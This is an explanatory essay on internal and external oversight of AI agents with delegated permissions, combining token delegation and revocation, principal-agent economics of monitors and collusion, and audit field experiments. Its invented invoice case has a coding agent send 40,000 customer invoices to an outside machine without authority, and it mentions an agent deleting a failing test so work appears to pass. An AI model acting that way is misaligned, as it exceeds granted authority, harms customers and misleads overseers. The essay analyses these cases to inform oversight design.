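# Internal and External Oversight of AI Agents with Delegated Permissions

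## What is an AI agent with delegated permissions, and who can oversee it?

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps with little human supervision. It reads files, calls other software and changes things. To do this for an organisation, it needs delegated permissions, meaning authority or access that a principal gives an agent to use on the principal's behalf. Examples include a password, a tool or the right to approve a payment. An overseer is a person, team, body or program that watches the agent and can report on it or stop it. Oversight is internal when the overseer answers to the organisation that runs the agent, and external when that organisation does not direct the overseer.

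The choice between the two is much older than AI, and economists worked out most of the theory with company managers, doctors and tenant farmers in mind. An invented case helps connect their terms with software. A company that sells an online invoicing service gives a coding agent permission to edit the repository (the shared store of the company's source code), deploy software (release a new version to customers) and spend up to $200 a month on rented computing. The case is ordinary. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists software development and deployment among three possible uses of agents to study.

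### Principals, agents and agency cost

An agent is a person or machine that acts on behalf of a principal, which is a person or organisation. The economist Ross (1973) called this relationship one of the oldest and most common in social life, and his examples included employer and employee, and the state and the governed. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines it more narrowly, as a contract under which a principal engages someone to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority to them. This authority distinguishes the coding agent from a pocket calculator, which performs a service but makes no decisions.

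Problems arise when the agent has information that the principal lacks. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) distinguishes two forms of this problem, hidden action and hidden information. With hidden action, the principal sees the result but not what the agent did, and so can tie rewards only to the result. More effort raises the probability that the result will exceed any given level, but because chance also affects the result, the principal cannot infer the action from it. With hidden information, the principal may observe the action but lacks the information the agent had when choosing it, and so cannot tell whether it was the right choice.

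The coding agent presents both problems. There is hidden action because a working invoice page could result from careful testing, or from luck after the agent deleted a test that kept failing. The company can also read every line of a repair and still not know whether a better one was available, because only the agent read the ten thousand lines of error logs beforehand. Recording software can reveal much of the hidden action, but somebody has to pay for the recording and the hours spent reading it.

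Jensen and Meckling's notion of agency cost puts that expense into a sum:

agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends to keep the agent acting in the principal's interests. Jensen and Meckling include budget limits and operating rules in it, so the $200 cap counts as well as the hours of code review. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or will compensate the principal if it does, as when a builder buys insurance. A program has no money to pledge, so the company or the agent's supplier has to pay for equivalent safeguards. Residual loss is the monetary value of any divergence from the principal's interests that remains despite monitoring and bonding.

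Suppose the company spends $3,000 a month on review and $1,000 on safeguards, and still loses $2,000 to bad changes, for a total of $6,000. If it doubles its spending on review to $6,000 and the losses fall to $500, the total rises to $7,500, so the company is better off accepting some errors. Jensen and Meckling reached the same result for managers. They thought managers' failure to maximise a firm's value was perfectly consistent with efficiency, because closing the gap also costs money.

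### How permissions work

A permission is often granted as a token, a string of data that a program presents to a server to prove that it may do something. Many agent systems rely on OAuth, an open standard that lets a person authorise an application to act for them without handing over a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can trade one token for another. A token can specify what its holder may do (its scope), which service it applies to, and how long it lasts, such as 1,800 seconds. Rights multiply quickly, because a request for three scopes at four services is a request for all twelve combinations. This is one reason security engineers recommend least privilege, the rule that a program should hold no more authority than its task needs.

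Jones and colleagues also distinguish impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the server that receives the token cannot tell the agent from the engineer it works for, whereas under delegation the token identifies the engineer as the subject and the agent as the actor. The difference matters for oversight because, under impersonation, if the agent deploys software at three in the morning while the engineer is asleep, the log will show that she deployed it. Accordingly, the first requirement listed in Ibrahim and Li's *Overlaying Governance* (2026) is that each agent have an identity distinct from any user's.

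Agents also pass permissions to other agents. Ibrahim and Li describe one coding agent that hands a job to a ticketing agent, and another that leaves pushing code to an agent that handles proposed changes. They want the scope of the permissions to narrow at every handover. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) covers cryptographic tokens that enforce this rule by letting the holder reduce a permission before passing it on, but not expand it.

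Keeping track of the chain of delegation is harder. An OAuth token can hold a nested record of who acted for whom, but the server that receives it must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. The earlier actors are listed for information. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent these chains across different kinds of token. Whether an overseer can trace a deployment back to the person who asked for it therefore depends a good deal on the software the company uses.

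Revocation looks like the weakest part because, unlike expiry, it needs someone to act and the message to arrive everywhere it should. A token exchange is a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one, so if the company cancels the coding agent's token, a token that a sub-agent obtained from it may keep working until it expires. Zhou and Zhang list related cases, such as a sub-agent that carries on after the parent agent has changed its plan, or a queued message that outlasts its approval. One system in their survey, VERA, treats delegations as a graph and lets an agent keep its access as long as one independent path of authorisation remains valid. This is sensible for an agent that several teams share, but revoking one delegation may not stop the agent. The NIST paper left the issuing and revoking of agents' keys open for public comment and drew over 600 formal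 responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

### One task, from instruction to log

An engineer asks an AI agent to find out why the invoice page takes twenty seconds to load and fix it. The company's authorisation server issues a thirty-minute token that names her as the subject and the agent as the actor, with scopes for reading and editing the repository. The agent reads the code and error logs, traces the delay to a slow database query and rewrites it.

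The coding agent then passes the testing to a sub-agent, whose narrower token allows it only to read the repository and run tests. The tests need a larger machine. Only the coding agent may spend money, so it rents one from an outside provider for $14. The tests pass. Company rules require human approval before any deployment, so the coding agent requests it at 10:25. The engineer reads the change and approves it, and the server issues a second token, valid for one deployment within the next minute. The new version goes live. The deployment system logs the time, the agent's identity, the engineer's name, her approval, and the old and new version numbers.

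Suppose the agent tested the query at a realistic scale by copying 40,000 real customer invoices, which someone had left in a repository folder, to the rented machine. The page now loads in a second, and the deployment log shows no errors. Zhou and Zhang warn that finishing a task does not establish that the agent stayed within its authority, and that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. The agent had permission to read the folder and rent the machine, but nobody had given it permission to send customers' data to another company.

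### Four jobs

In the invoice case, an overseer should have seen what was happening, judged it, stopped it and reported it. None of these tasks should fall to the coding agent itself. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that organisations control agency problems similarly, by separating those who initiate and implement decisions from those who ratify and monitor them.

**Seeing** the transfer requires a record of it, and the deployment log has none because the copying took place elsewhere. Booth and colleagues want systems to tie each action to the identity of the agent that took it, and they ask how agents might keep tamper-proof logs of their actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a chain of records from the source data to the final effect, with an entry for every handoff between agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation*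 (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. The choice affects how soon an overseer sees the transfer, since a continuous monitor could catch the file as it leaves, while a monthly review might find it three weeks later.

**Judging** means comparing what happened with what the principal allowed or would have wanted. A rule can flag a large outgoing file, but someone has to know that these invoices are real and that the provider has no contract to hold them. Human attention is scarce, so an engineer who has to approve two hundred changes a day may judge very few of them, even after looking at every one. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management research and ask how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

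**Stopping** covers refusing an approval, revoking a token and undoing what the agent has done. Its effectiveness depends on whether the act is reversible. The company can restore the old invoice page within minutes, but it can never be sure it has recalled every copy of a file. When the company can't reliably undo an act, the overseer has to step in beforehand, and only someone with live access to the company's systems can do that.

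**Reporting** means telling someone who can act on the finding, such as the engineer's manager, the board, a regulator or the customers. Of the four jobs, reporting depends least on technical access and most on whom the overseer answers to.

### From the engineering team to the regulator

Few overseers do all four jobs. The likely candidates range from the team in charge of the agent to the state, and the table shows the usual arrangement for each.

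| Overseer | Employer | Payer | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that runs the agent | The company | The company | Live logs, tokens and code | Can revoke a token at once |
| Separate internal audit team | The company, under another manager | The company | Records and staff on request, mostly after the event | Reports to senior management or the board |
| Hired outside auditor | An audit firm | The company, as the firm's client | Whatever the contract allows | Gives or withholds an opinion |
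| Public regulator | The state | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | Whatever the law lets it demand | Can order changes, impose fines or forbid a practice |

"Internal" and "external" are rough labels because the columns do not vary together. The hired auditor has an outside employer but depends on the company's fees. This arrangement is not odd, and Jensen and Meckling set out to explain why managers themselves would hire independent auditors to vouch for their accounts. The regulator has the most authority but ordinarily cannot see the repository. An embedded evaluator does not fit any of the four rows, because they are employed by an outside body but work inside the company with access close to that of its staff.

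The labels "internal" and "external" are meant to indicate independence, the degree to which an overseer's pay, career and access do not depend on those it checks. Independence also varies within a single organisation. An internal auditor who owes her promotion to the head of engineering is less independent than a colleague who answers to the board. By the same test, a monitoring program that the company can switch off is internal oversight, even if an outside firm wrote it.

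### Two delegations at once

So far the company has been the only principal, but Arrow used the word more broadly. He treated a driver who causes a collision as an agent and the person hit as the principal, and a polluter as the agent of society, because in both cases one party's care is hard to observe and another party bears the result. On that reading, the invoicing company is also an agent. Its customers rely on it to look after their records, and so do the people named on the invoices, many of whom have never heard of the company. These principals hold no tokens and cannot revoke permissions, but they set the terms through contracts, liability and the law.

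The second delegation affects how much oversight the first one needs. When the company weighs $3,000 of review against $2,000 of losses, it counts only its own losses. A leak of 40,000 invoices may take the company an afternoon to deal with and do its customers much more harm, and if the customers never find out, the company won't pay for most of that harm. The amount of oversight that costs the company least can therefore be too little for everyone else.

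Often the two principals want the same thing. If the engineering team notices the copied file at 10:40 and wipes the rented machine, it serves both its employer and the customers, and does so faster than any outsider could. The principals' interests are most likely to conflict over reporting. The engineer who finds the file must report it to the company, which then decides whether to tell 40,000 customers. A law may require the company to tell them, but that law can be enforced only if someone outside the company can find out that it didn't.

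## When does economic theory favour an inside monitor, and when an outside one?

The engineer who finds the 40,000 copied invoices may be the person who left them in the repository folder, which would be a reason to keep quiet that an outsider would not have. But a stake in the finding can also make someone look harder. *External vs Internal Monitors* (Will, 1998) works out when each effect is stronger. It starts by asking why companies pay management consultants to find problems that their own staff could find, and the answer depends on how the finding would affect the staff.

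### Paying someone to look

In Will's model, a company is in a good state with probability q and a bad state otherwise, and cannot observe which. It is considering a change, such as a restructuring, that would help in the bad state and do damage in the good one. Before deciding, the company can ask a monitor to investigate. A monitor who puts in effort worth e gets a signal, "good" or "bad", that is correct with probability p, which is more than one half. A monitor who makes no effort still gets a signal, but it is right only half the time. The company sees the signal but not the effort, so the problem of hidden action now applies to the overseer. The company makes the change only if the signal is bad.

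The monitor can be an employee or an independent outsider. Will assumes that both have equal skill and equal costs, and that they differ only in that the change affects the employee and not the outsider. The employee gains b if the company makes the change in the bad state and g if it makes the change in the good state, and either number can be negative. The insider here is the person affected by the finding, not a separate audit department. An example is a team that reviews the coding agent it runs and could lose the agent after a bad report.

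Everyone in the model is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average payoffs. The company can tie pay to the signal but not to the decision's outcome, because the benefits may take years to measure. It also cannot fine a monitor, so pay never falls below zero.

The company has to make effort more attractive than idleness. Let z be the probability of a bad signal when the monitor works, so that z = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, and let w be the extra pay for a bad signal over a good one. The monitor works only if one of these conditions holds:

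employee: (z − ½)w + (p − ½)[(1 − q)b − qg] ≥ e

outsider: (z − ½)w ≥ e

Both conditions contain the bonus, w. Effort changes the chance of a bad signal from one half to z, and so changes the chance of earning w. The employee's condition has a further term for how better information affects him personally. If he gains from change in the bad state, this term is positive and a smaller bonus is enough to motivate him. If he loses, he would rather the company never found out, and the bonus has to be larger to overcome his reluctance.

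With q = 0.3, p = 0.9, an effort cost of 1 and no effect on the employee in the good state, z is 0.66. The bad state is more likely, so the company does best to pay only for a bad signal. An outsider's effort raises the chance of that signal by 0.16, so the bonus must be 1 ÷ 0.16 = 6.25. The company pays it 66% of the time, or 4.125 on average.

Suppose the employee gains 2 from change in the bad state. His effort raises the chance that the state is bad and the company acts on it from 0.35 to 0.63, which is worth 0.56 to him. The bonus has to supply only the other 0.44, so it falls to 2.75, or 1.815 on average. If he loses 2 instead, the bonus must cover 1.56, so it rises to 9.75, or 6.435 on average. He still bears that loss if the company hires an outsider, and he will leave unless the company makes up his expected loss of 0.63 × 2 = 1.26. An outsider therefore costs the company 4.125 +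 1.26 = 5.385 on average.

| Effect of the change on the employee in the bad state | Expected pay, inside monitor | Expected pay, outside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 3.57 or more | 0 | 4.125 |
| Gains 2 | 1.815 | 4.125 |
| No effect | 4.125 | 4.125 |
| Loses 2 | 6.435 | 5.385 |

More generally, the company strictly prefers the inside monitor if and only if the employee's interests align with its own (Will's Proposition 1). In the example, each unit of loss to the employee adds 1.155 to the cost of motivating him to monitor, but only 0.63 to the cost of compensating him when someone else monitors. If staff could not easily leave, the company might not pay even the 0.63, which would make the outside monitor cheaper still.

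Whether employees' interests align with the owners' depends on the kind of problem. If demand for the company's products falls, owners and staff both need the company to adapt, so an employee has his own reasons to diagnose the problem correctly. If the company is overstaffed, the staff would prefer that nobody noticed. Will concludes that insiders are better at detecting problems that originate outside the company, and outsiders at detecting problems that originate inside it. By the same reasoning, an engineering team has more reason to discover that an attacker is feeding its coding agent malicious instructions than to discover that the team itself gave the agent far too many permissions.

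The ranking of the two monitors is less sensitive to the model's assumptions than the pay figures are. Effort changes how often a bad signal appears only because one state is more likely than the other, so if q were 0.45 instead of 0.3, the outsider's expected pay would rise from 4.125 to 13.5. If q were exactly one half, no bonus of this kind would get an outsider to work. A company that could check later whether the report had been right could pay for careful work much more cheaply. The assumption that both monitors are equally skilled also matters. Will mentions the economist Oliver Williamson's argument that internal auditors can expect more cooperation than auditors from another firm. If cooperation makes an insider's signal more accurate, he could remain the better choice even when his interests differ slightly from the company's.

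Will also examined the popular idea that consultants make useful scapegoats, because staff who resent a restructuring can put less pressure on a stranger than on a colleague. In this version, the company hires the inside monitor in addition to its existing staff, and his colleagues punish him for a change made in the good state, when none was needed. Some pressure helps the company. With the numbers above, a penalty worth 5.95 for a false alarm gives the inside monitor his own reason to check carefully, which cuts his expected pay from 4.125 to about 1.18. The outsider becomes cheaper only when the penalty exceeds about 104. This assumes that colleagues forgive correct alarms, however painful. If they punished those too, the monitor would have less incentive to check.

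### When an idle monitor has nothing to show

So far, a monitor who made no effort could still submit a guess that might be right. Will then considers tasks where a monitor must exert effort to get any signal, and even then gets one only some of the time.

This makes idleness easier to detect, and the outsider's premium disappears. The company pays only for a signal, and the average payment need only cover the cost of effort, so in the example it falls from 4.125 to 1. The same arrangement works with an employee who expects to lose from the change, as long as the company also compensates him for that expected loss, which it would have to do in either case. Insider and outsider then cost the same, even though the employee's interests conflict with the company's.

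The employee and the outsider still differ when the employee expects to gain from the change, and the better choice then depends on what the company does if no signal arrives. Suppose that effort produces a signal half the time and the employee gains 2, as before. If the company makes the change by default, he can get his gain by doing nothing, and motivating him costs 1.07, compared with 1 for an outsider. If the company leaves things alone by default, he has to find the evidence to get his gain, and his expected pay falls to 0.37.

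Reviews of AI agents come in both kinds. An engineer who approves a proposed change produces a signal whether or not she read the code, so her effort affects only the signal's accuracy. An engineer who must produce the log entry proving that an unauthorised transfer took place has to look for it. Will's reasoning implies that a conflict of interest does more damage in the approval job, where the company has to pay extra to overcome it.

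### When the monitor can make things up

Will's Proposition 3 is that a company that cannot verify the signal, and has to take the monitor's word for it, employs an inside monitor if it employs one at all. To make an outsider report honestly, the company must pay the same for either answer, since any difference would tempt the outsider to give the better-paid one. But equal pay gives the outsider no reason to do the work, whereas an employee who gains from a correctly timed change has one. An employee whose interests conflict with the company's is no use as a monitor either.

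In Will's summary of this result, that internal monitoring is "weakly dominant", the word "weakly" therefore covers many cases in which neither monitor is worth having. In the running example, Will's condition requires the employee to gain at least 4.05 from change in the bad state. That threshold is too low, because the condition rules out idleness and lying separately but not together. An employee who wants the change could skip the investigation and announce "bad" every time. Deterring that requires a gain of about 5.95, so the result still holds, but over a narrower range.

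Some evidence falls between hard proof and mere assertion because a monitor can hide or alter it but cannot create it from nothing. With such evidence, an outside monitor is viable again if effort determines how often a signal arrives, because the company can pay the same for either signal and nothing if the monitor reports no signal. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, also found that forgery matters. In Kessler's model, more frequent audit evidence helps the principal if the auditor can falsify evidence, but not if the auditor is honest or colludes but can only conceal evidence. The tamper-proof logs that Booth and colleagues ask about would therefore widen the choice of people whom a company could sensibly pay to read them, as well as recording what an agent did.

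### The price of silence

In Will's model, nobody has anything to offer the monitor. Collusion becomes possible once the person being monitored can pay for silence. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that such coalitions can considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication within an organisation. Most later work on bribed supervisors builds on the version published in 1986.

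The University of Oslo's *Lecture 4. Supervision, Collusion and Delegation* sets out the idea in algebra, which is easier to follow with dollar amounts. Suppose a job costs a contractor either nothing or $1,000, with equal probability, and only he knows which. The company values the job at $2,000 or more, so it would rather pay $1,000 every time than risk a refusal. It then hires a supervisor. When a job costs the contractor nothing, the supervisor can prove it 80% of the time. The company pays the contractor nothing for those jobs, saving an average of $400 per job overall.

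A contractor with a cheap job now has $1,000 to lose from an honest report, and he will pay up to that much to suppress it. Suppose a bribe is worth only half as much to the supervisor as it costs the contractor, perhaps because it has to take the form of favours. The company can then match a $1,000 bribe by paying the supervisor $500 for every cheap job she reports. She reports one 40% of the time, so the rewards cost the company an average of $200 a job, which is half of what her work was worth. If bribes kept their full value, the reward would have to be $1,000 and the supervisor would save the company nothing.

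This example assumes that the supervisor can hide a finding but cannot invent one, and that she and the contractor can enforce a secret bargain. The second assumption is made for convenience, since neither could sue the other over a bribe. Preventing collusion would cost the company nothing if the supervisor could pay $200 up front for the post and earn it back in rewards, but few employees could accept those terms.

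Later papers identified two further problems. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added an earlier bargain in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor, so there is never a finding to hide. The company can ignore this possibility if supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) studied supervisors who can also use threats to extort money from agents who have behaved well. Rewarding supervisors for damaging reports protects against bribery but encourages this extortion. They found that a principal may do best to tolerate some bribery but no extortion, because extortion makes good behaviour more expensive, whereas an agent who behaves badly at least has to pay the bribe. Their remedy is again to make information harder to fake.

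### An outsider to check the insider

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) shows how heavier punishment can make collusion harder to prevent. In its model, shareholders use an auditor's report to decide what to pay a manager who has private information. A manager who faces a $10,000 penalty will pay the auditor up to $10,000 to avoid it, so raising the penalty to $50,000 also raises the bribe that the shareholders may have to outbid. They therefore do not want the greatest possible deterrence, even when punishments have no upper limit. A small penalty fails too, because auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

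Kofman and Lawarree give the shareholders two kinds of auditor. The internal auditor costs nothing but may collude with the manager, while the external auditor is expensive and never colludes. They found that it can be optimal to use the internal auditor and send in the external one at random. Suppose, for illustration, that a manager would pay an internal auditor $5,000 to bury a finding, and that an external audit costs $10,000 and always uncovers the cover-up. With a one-in-five chance of an external audit each year, the audits cost $2,000 a year on average. They deter the internal auditor from taking the bribe if exposure would cost her more than $25,000, as losing a good job might well do. If she would lose less than that, the external audits have to be more frequent.

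In Kofman and Lawarree's model, the outsider's main job is to keep the insider honest, whereas in Will's model the company appoints one monitor or the other. Kofman and Lawarree's result depends on their assumption that the outsider is incorruptible. That assumption may not hold for a hired audit firm that wants the client's business again next year.

Kofman and Lawarree (1996) dropped that assumption. When every available supervisor might take a bribe, the principal can appoint a second one and set the two against each other, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two suspects does better by confessing whatever the other does. If the rules reward a supervisor who reports and punish one whose silence the other exposes, neither can safely take a bribe to stay silent. Two supervisors may cost too much, so Kofman and Lawarree also considered sending the second only some of the time. In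 this design, the second supervisor is valuable because it might contradict the first, even though it can be just as corruptible.

### Why the principal should not do all the checking

If supervisors take bribes, a principal might prefer to check the agent in person. *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1997) compares monitoring by the principal with delegating it to a supervisor. Both use identical monitoring technologies, so the supervisor has no advantage in skill or cost. Whoever monitors sees the result privately, and the principal cannot commit in advance to monitoring. The principal still benefits from delegating, for two reasons.

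One is what Strausz calls the incentive effect. A principal who monitors in person will check only if it seems worth the expense. But once the agent's pay is generous enough to make hard work likely, a check will probably find nothing wrong, so the principal is tempted to skip it. The agent can foresee this and slack off. A principal who uses a supervisor can set one set of payments to make the supervisor check and another to make the agent work.

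The commitment effect concerns wages that the principal could not otherwise credibly promise. Suppose an owner promises a $1,000 bonus if she finds that the work was careful. Only she sees what she finds, so she can save $1,000 by hiding a favourable finding. A supervisor who does not pay the bonus has no such incentive, so the agent can believe the promise.

Collusion weakens this second advantage because it limits the rewards that the principal can safely offer, and so the range of wages she can commit to. The incentive effect remains, and delegation is still profitable. Strausz's argument supports separating the person who checks the work from the person who saves money when the check goes a particular way, but it gives no reason to prefer employees to outsiders.

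### Watching the work or auditing it later

Economists who write about the timing of checks usually use "monitoring" for checks made while the agent is working, or at least before the result is known, and "auditing" for checks made afterwards. In the invoice case, the approval at 10:25 is monitoring and a review at the end of the month is auditing.

De Chiara and Livio (2017), in *The threat of corruption and the optimal supervisory task*, found that monitoring is better at preventing corruption. The supervisor reports before the company's profit is known, without knowing whether circumstances were favourable. The company can use this uncertainty to design a pay scheme that prevents every form of corruption at a lower cost.

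The timing of a check matters even without corruption. Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, compares two equally efficient ways for a principal to verify an agent's effort, one before the result and one after it (auditing). An auditing principal has more information because she has already seen the result, but this puts her at a disadvantage. She has to motivate the agent to work and also be willing to pay for the check, and these aims conflict because there is little to find when the agent works hard. Auditing makes the conflict worse, so it requires steeper incentives.

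Other assumptions can favour auditing. Cont (2001), in *On Monitoring Timing in Hierarchies*, assumed an honest monitor and found that auditing is better when the principal can impose strong punishments and courts will enforce them. An early signal lets her adjust what she asks the agent to produce, while the late signal from an audit lets her punish the agent. Angelucci and Russo (2012) assumed nearly the opposite, that nobody can verify the information and that the supervisor and the agent can make a deal before or after the agent acts. Appointing a supervisor is then useful if and only if the principal does so before the agent acts.

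The case for waiting until after the event to check is strongest when the auditor is honest, the evidence would stand up in court and the agent has something to lose. Where collusion is a serious danger, theory favours an earlier check. Timing affects the choice between an inside and an outside monitor because, in practice, the company's own team usually has live access, while a hired auditor usually arrives after the event. In the models, either kind of overseer could do either job.

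### When another overseer makes things worse

The supervisors considered so far report to a principal who then decides what to do. In many organisations the overseer makes that decision, and the people at the top see little more than the results. *Oversight and Hierarchies* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) models such a chain, with voters at the top, an official at the bottom and one or more overseers in between. The voters cannot investigate, but an overseer can, at a cost, try to learn how hard the official worked and how difficult the conditions were. The model has no bribes or bonuses, so voters and overseers can reward or punish whoever is directly below them only by keeping or firing them.

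Suppose an official who works hard succeeds 72% of the time in easy conditions and 36% in hard ones. A lazy official succeeds 24% of the time in easy conditions and 12% in hard ones. With no overseer, the voters keep the official after a success and fire him after a failure. If he values the job highly enough, he works hard in both conditions.

Suppose there is now one overseer between the voters and the official. The voters cannot see whether she investigated, so they can only motivate her to investigate by judging her decision by the result. They keep her if she kept an official who went on to succeed or fired one who went on to fail. She will therefore fire the official whenever failure is more likely than success. In hard conditions even a diligent official fails 64% of the time, so she fires him even when he has worked hard. He expects this and stops trying when conditions are hard.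 Landa and Le Bihan prove that if there is one overseer and investigating costs her anything at all, no salary for her or the official will get him to work hard in both conditions. With other success rates, he works hard in neither condition.

A second overseer above the first can repair the damage. The voters judge her by whether her decision to keep or fire the first overseer matched the result, and they ignore what the first overseer did to the official. She keeps the first overseer only when she learns that the official worked hard in easy conditions, and she is more likely to learn anything if the first overseer has already investigated. This gives him a reason to investigate. His job no longer depends on whether he keeps or fires the official, so he is free to reward hard work in any conditions. With the success rates above, the official can again work hard in both conditions, provided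 that all three jobs are valuable enough. The arrangement looks fragile, though, because it relies on the first overseer to reward hard work when he has nothing to gain or lose by it.

More information can also make oversight worse. If the overseers see the result before they decide whether to keep the official, none of them will investigate, because they can copy the voters' rule and keep whoever succeeded. The official then behaves as he would without overseers, and the voters pay the overseers' salaries for no benefit.

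Landa and Le Bihan also compared the hierarchy with outside auditors, who can report on the official but cannot fire him, and found that the hierarchy can be more attractive to the principal. Their warning about a single overseer applies most directly to principals who cannot tell whether an overseer did any work. A company that puts one manager in charge of a coding agent and judges her only by whether each release succeeds is in a similar position to the voters, except that it could check her work by asking to see her notes.

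## What happened when human organisations used inside and outside checks?

The models reach different conclusions about monitors partly because they rest on different assumptions about people, for example that nobody can bribe an outside auditor, or that an employee will bury a finding that hurts him. Four bodies of evidence show how real overseers behaved. Two are randomised experiments, on pollution auditors in India and road-building in Indonesia, which support claims about cause and effect. The other two are the official inquiry into Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which had no comparison group, and a statistical study of internal audit departments, which found an association. None of these studies randomly assigned organisations an inside or outside overseer while keeping everything else the same. The overseers also differed in other ways, which explain much of what happened.

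### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Most of these factories choose and pay a private firm to do it. The firm's auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this arrangement produced honest readings and whether a different one would do better.

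The existing system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample. Auditors and factories both said that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

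The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers picked each factory's auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

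To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the repeat readings, so a perfect match scored zero. The final score combined six water pollutants and three air pollutants. One of the water pollutants was biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste will use up in a river. At factories whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, the repeat readings averaged 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203, against a legal limit of 30. An auditor who reported 28 at a factory with the average repeat reading would score (28 − 191) ÷ 203, or about −0.8, on that pollutant.

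In Will's model, outsiders who earn the same whichever answer they give have no reason to do the work, but here the repeat readings gave outsiders a reason to do it.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some factories under the usual audit system, without warning the auditors, to check how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the limit for suspended particulate matter (soot and dust), including 73% in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of the limit. The repeat readings showed that 59% of the factories were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut this share by 23 percentage points, to about 5%.

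Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, so the researchers could check whether the reform had simply attracted more honest firms. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. Its people, training and equipment were the same under both systems, but under the new rules someone else chose and paid the firm and might check its work.

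Factories in the reformed system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control factories. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly all of the overall improvement came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The size of the effect also depends on a few control factories with extremely high readings. The researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine, but capping them reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

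Because the researchers assigned factories at random, the gains in honesty and the fall in pollution can be attributed to the reform as a whole. The experiment was too small to test the lottery, the central pool, the higher fee and the repeat readings separately. Roughly three in ten factories submitted no audit in a given year, with or without the reform. Duflo and colleagues warned that the results might weaken after two years if the people doing the repeat readings began to collude with the auditors. They estimated costs of about $1,300 per factory and benefits of about $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

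Every auditor in the experiment was an outsider, so the usual system was external oversight in the ordinary sense, but it still produced false reports on a large scale. An outside auditor can have very little independence when the audited firm chooses and pays it, even if it has its own offices, staff and licence.

### Village roads in Indonesia

All the checks in Gujarat came from outside, whereas *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared outside auditors with local people who had a personal stake in the work. The experiment took place in 2003 and 2004 in 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A national programme financed by a World Bank loan supplied the money, typically about $8,800 per village. In each village an elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and explained its spending at three public meetings.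 The meeting had to approve the accounts before the team could receive its next payment.

A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government's development audit agency. Olken raised this to 100% in 283 villages and told them so before road building began. The auditors would examine the accounts, inspect the road and read their findings aloud to the village. He chose these villages by subdistrict, because a village that saw auditors next door might behave as though it expected them too.

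Separately, Olken tried to strengthen checks by the villagers. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head usually decides who gets one. In about two-thirds of the villages, Olken had 300 or 500 invitations distributed before each meeting. Half of these villages also received anonymous comment forms, which an enumerator collected from sealed boxes and summarised at the meeting. The villagers were insiders only in a loose sense. They lived with the road and knew the people building it, but they did not answer to the building team, and they were among the team's principals in Arrow's broad sense of the word.

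To find out how much money had gone missing, engineers dug ten holes in each road and estimated the volume of sand, rock and gravel. Other staff collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Some material always blows away or sinks into the ground, so the team built four short test roads under supervision to learn how much loss to allow for. Olken then compared the estimated cost with the cost the village had reported. He measured the gap as the difference between the logarithms of the two amounts, so a village that reported 80 million rupiah for a road worth 63 million had about 24% missing, which was close to the average.

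Making an audit certain reduced missing spending on roads from 27.7% to 19.2%. When Olken included culverts, retaining walls and other works built alongside the road, the reduction was about nine percentage points in every version of the analysis. The estimate for roads alone is less secure, and in one version it falls to 4.8 points and is no longer statistically significant. Olken summarises the effect as a reduction of about eight points.

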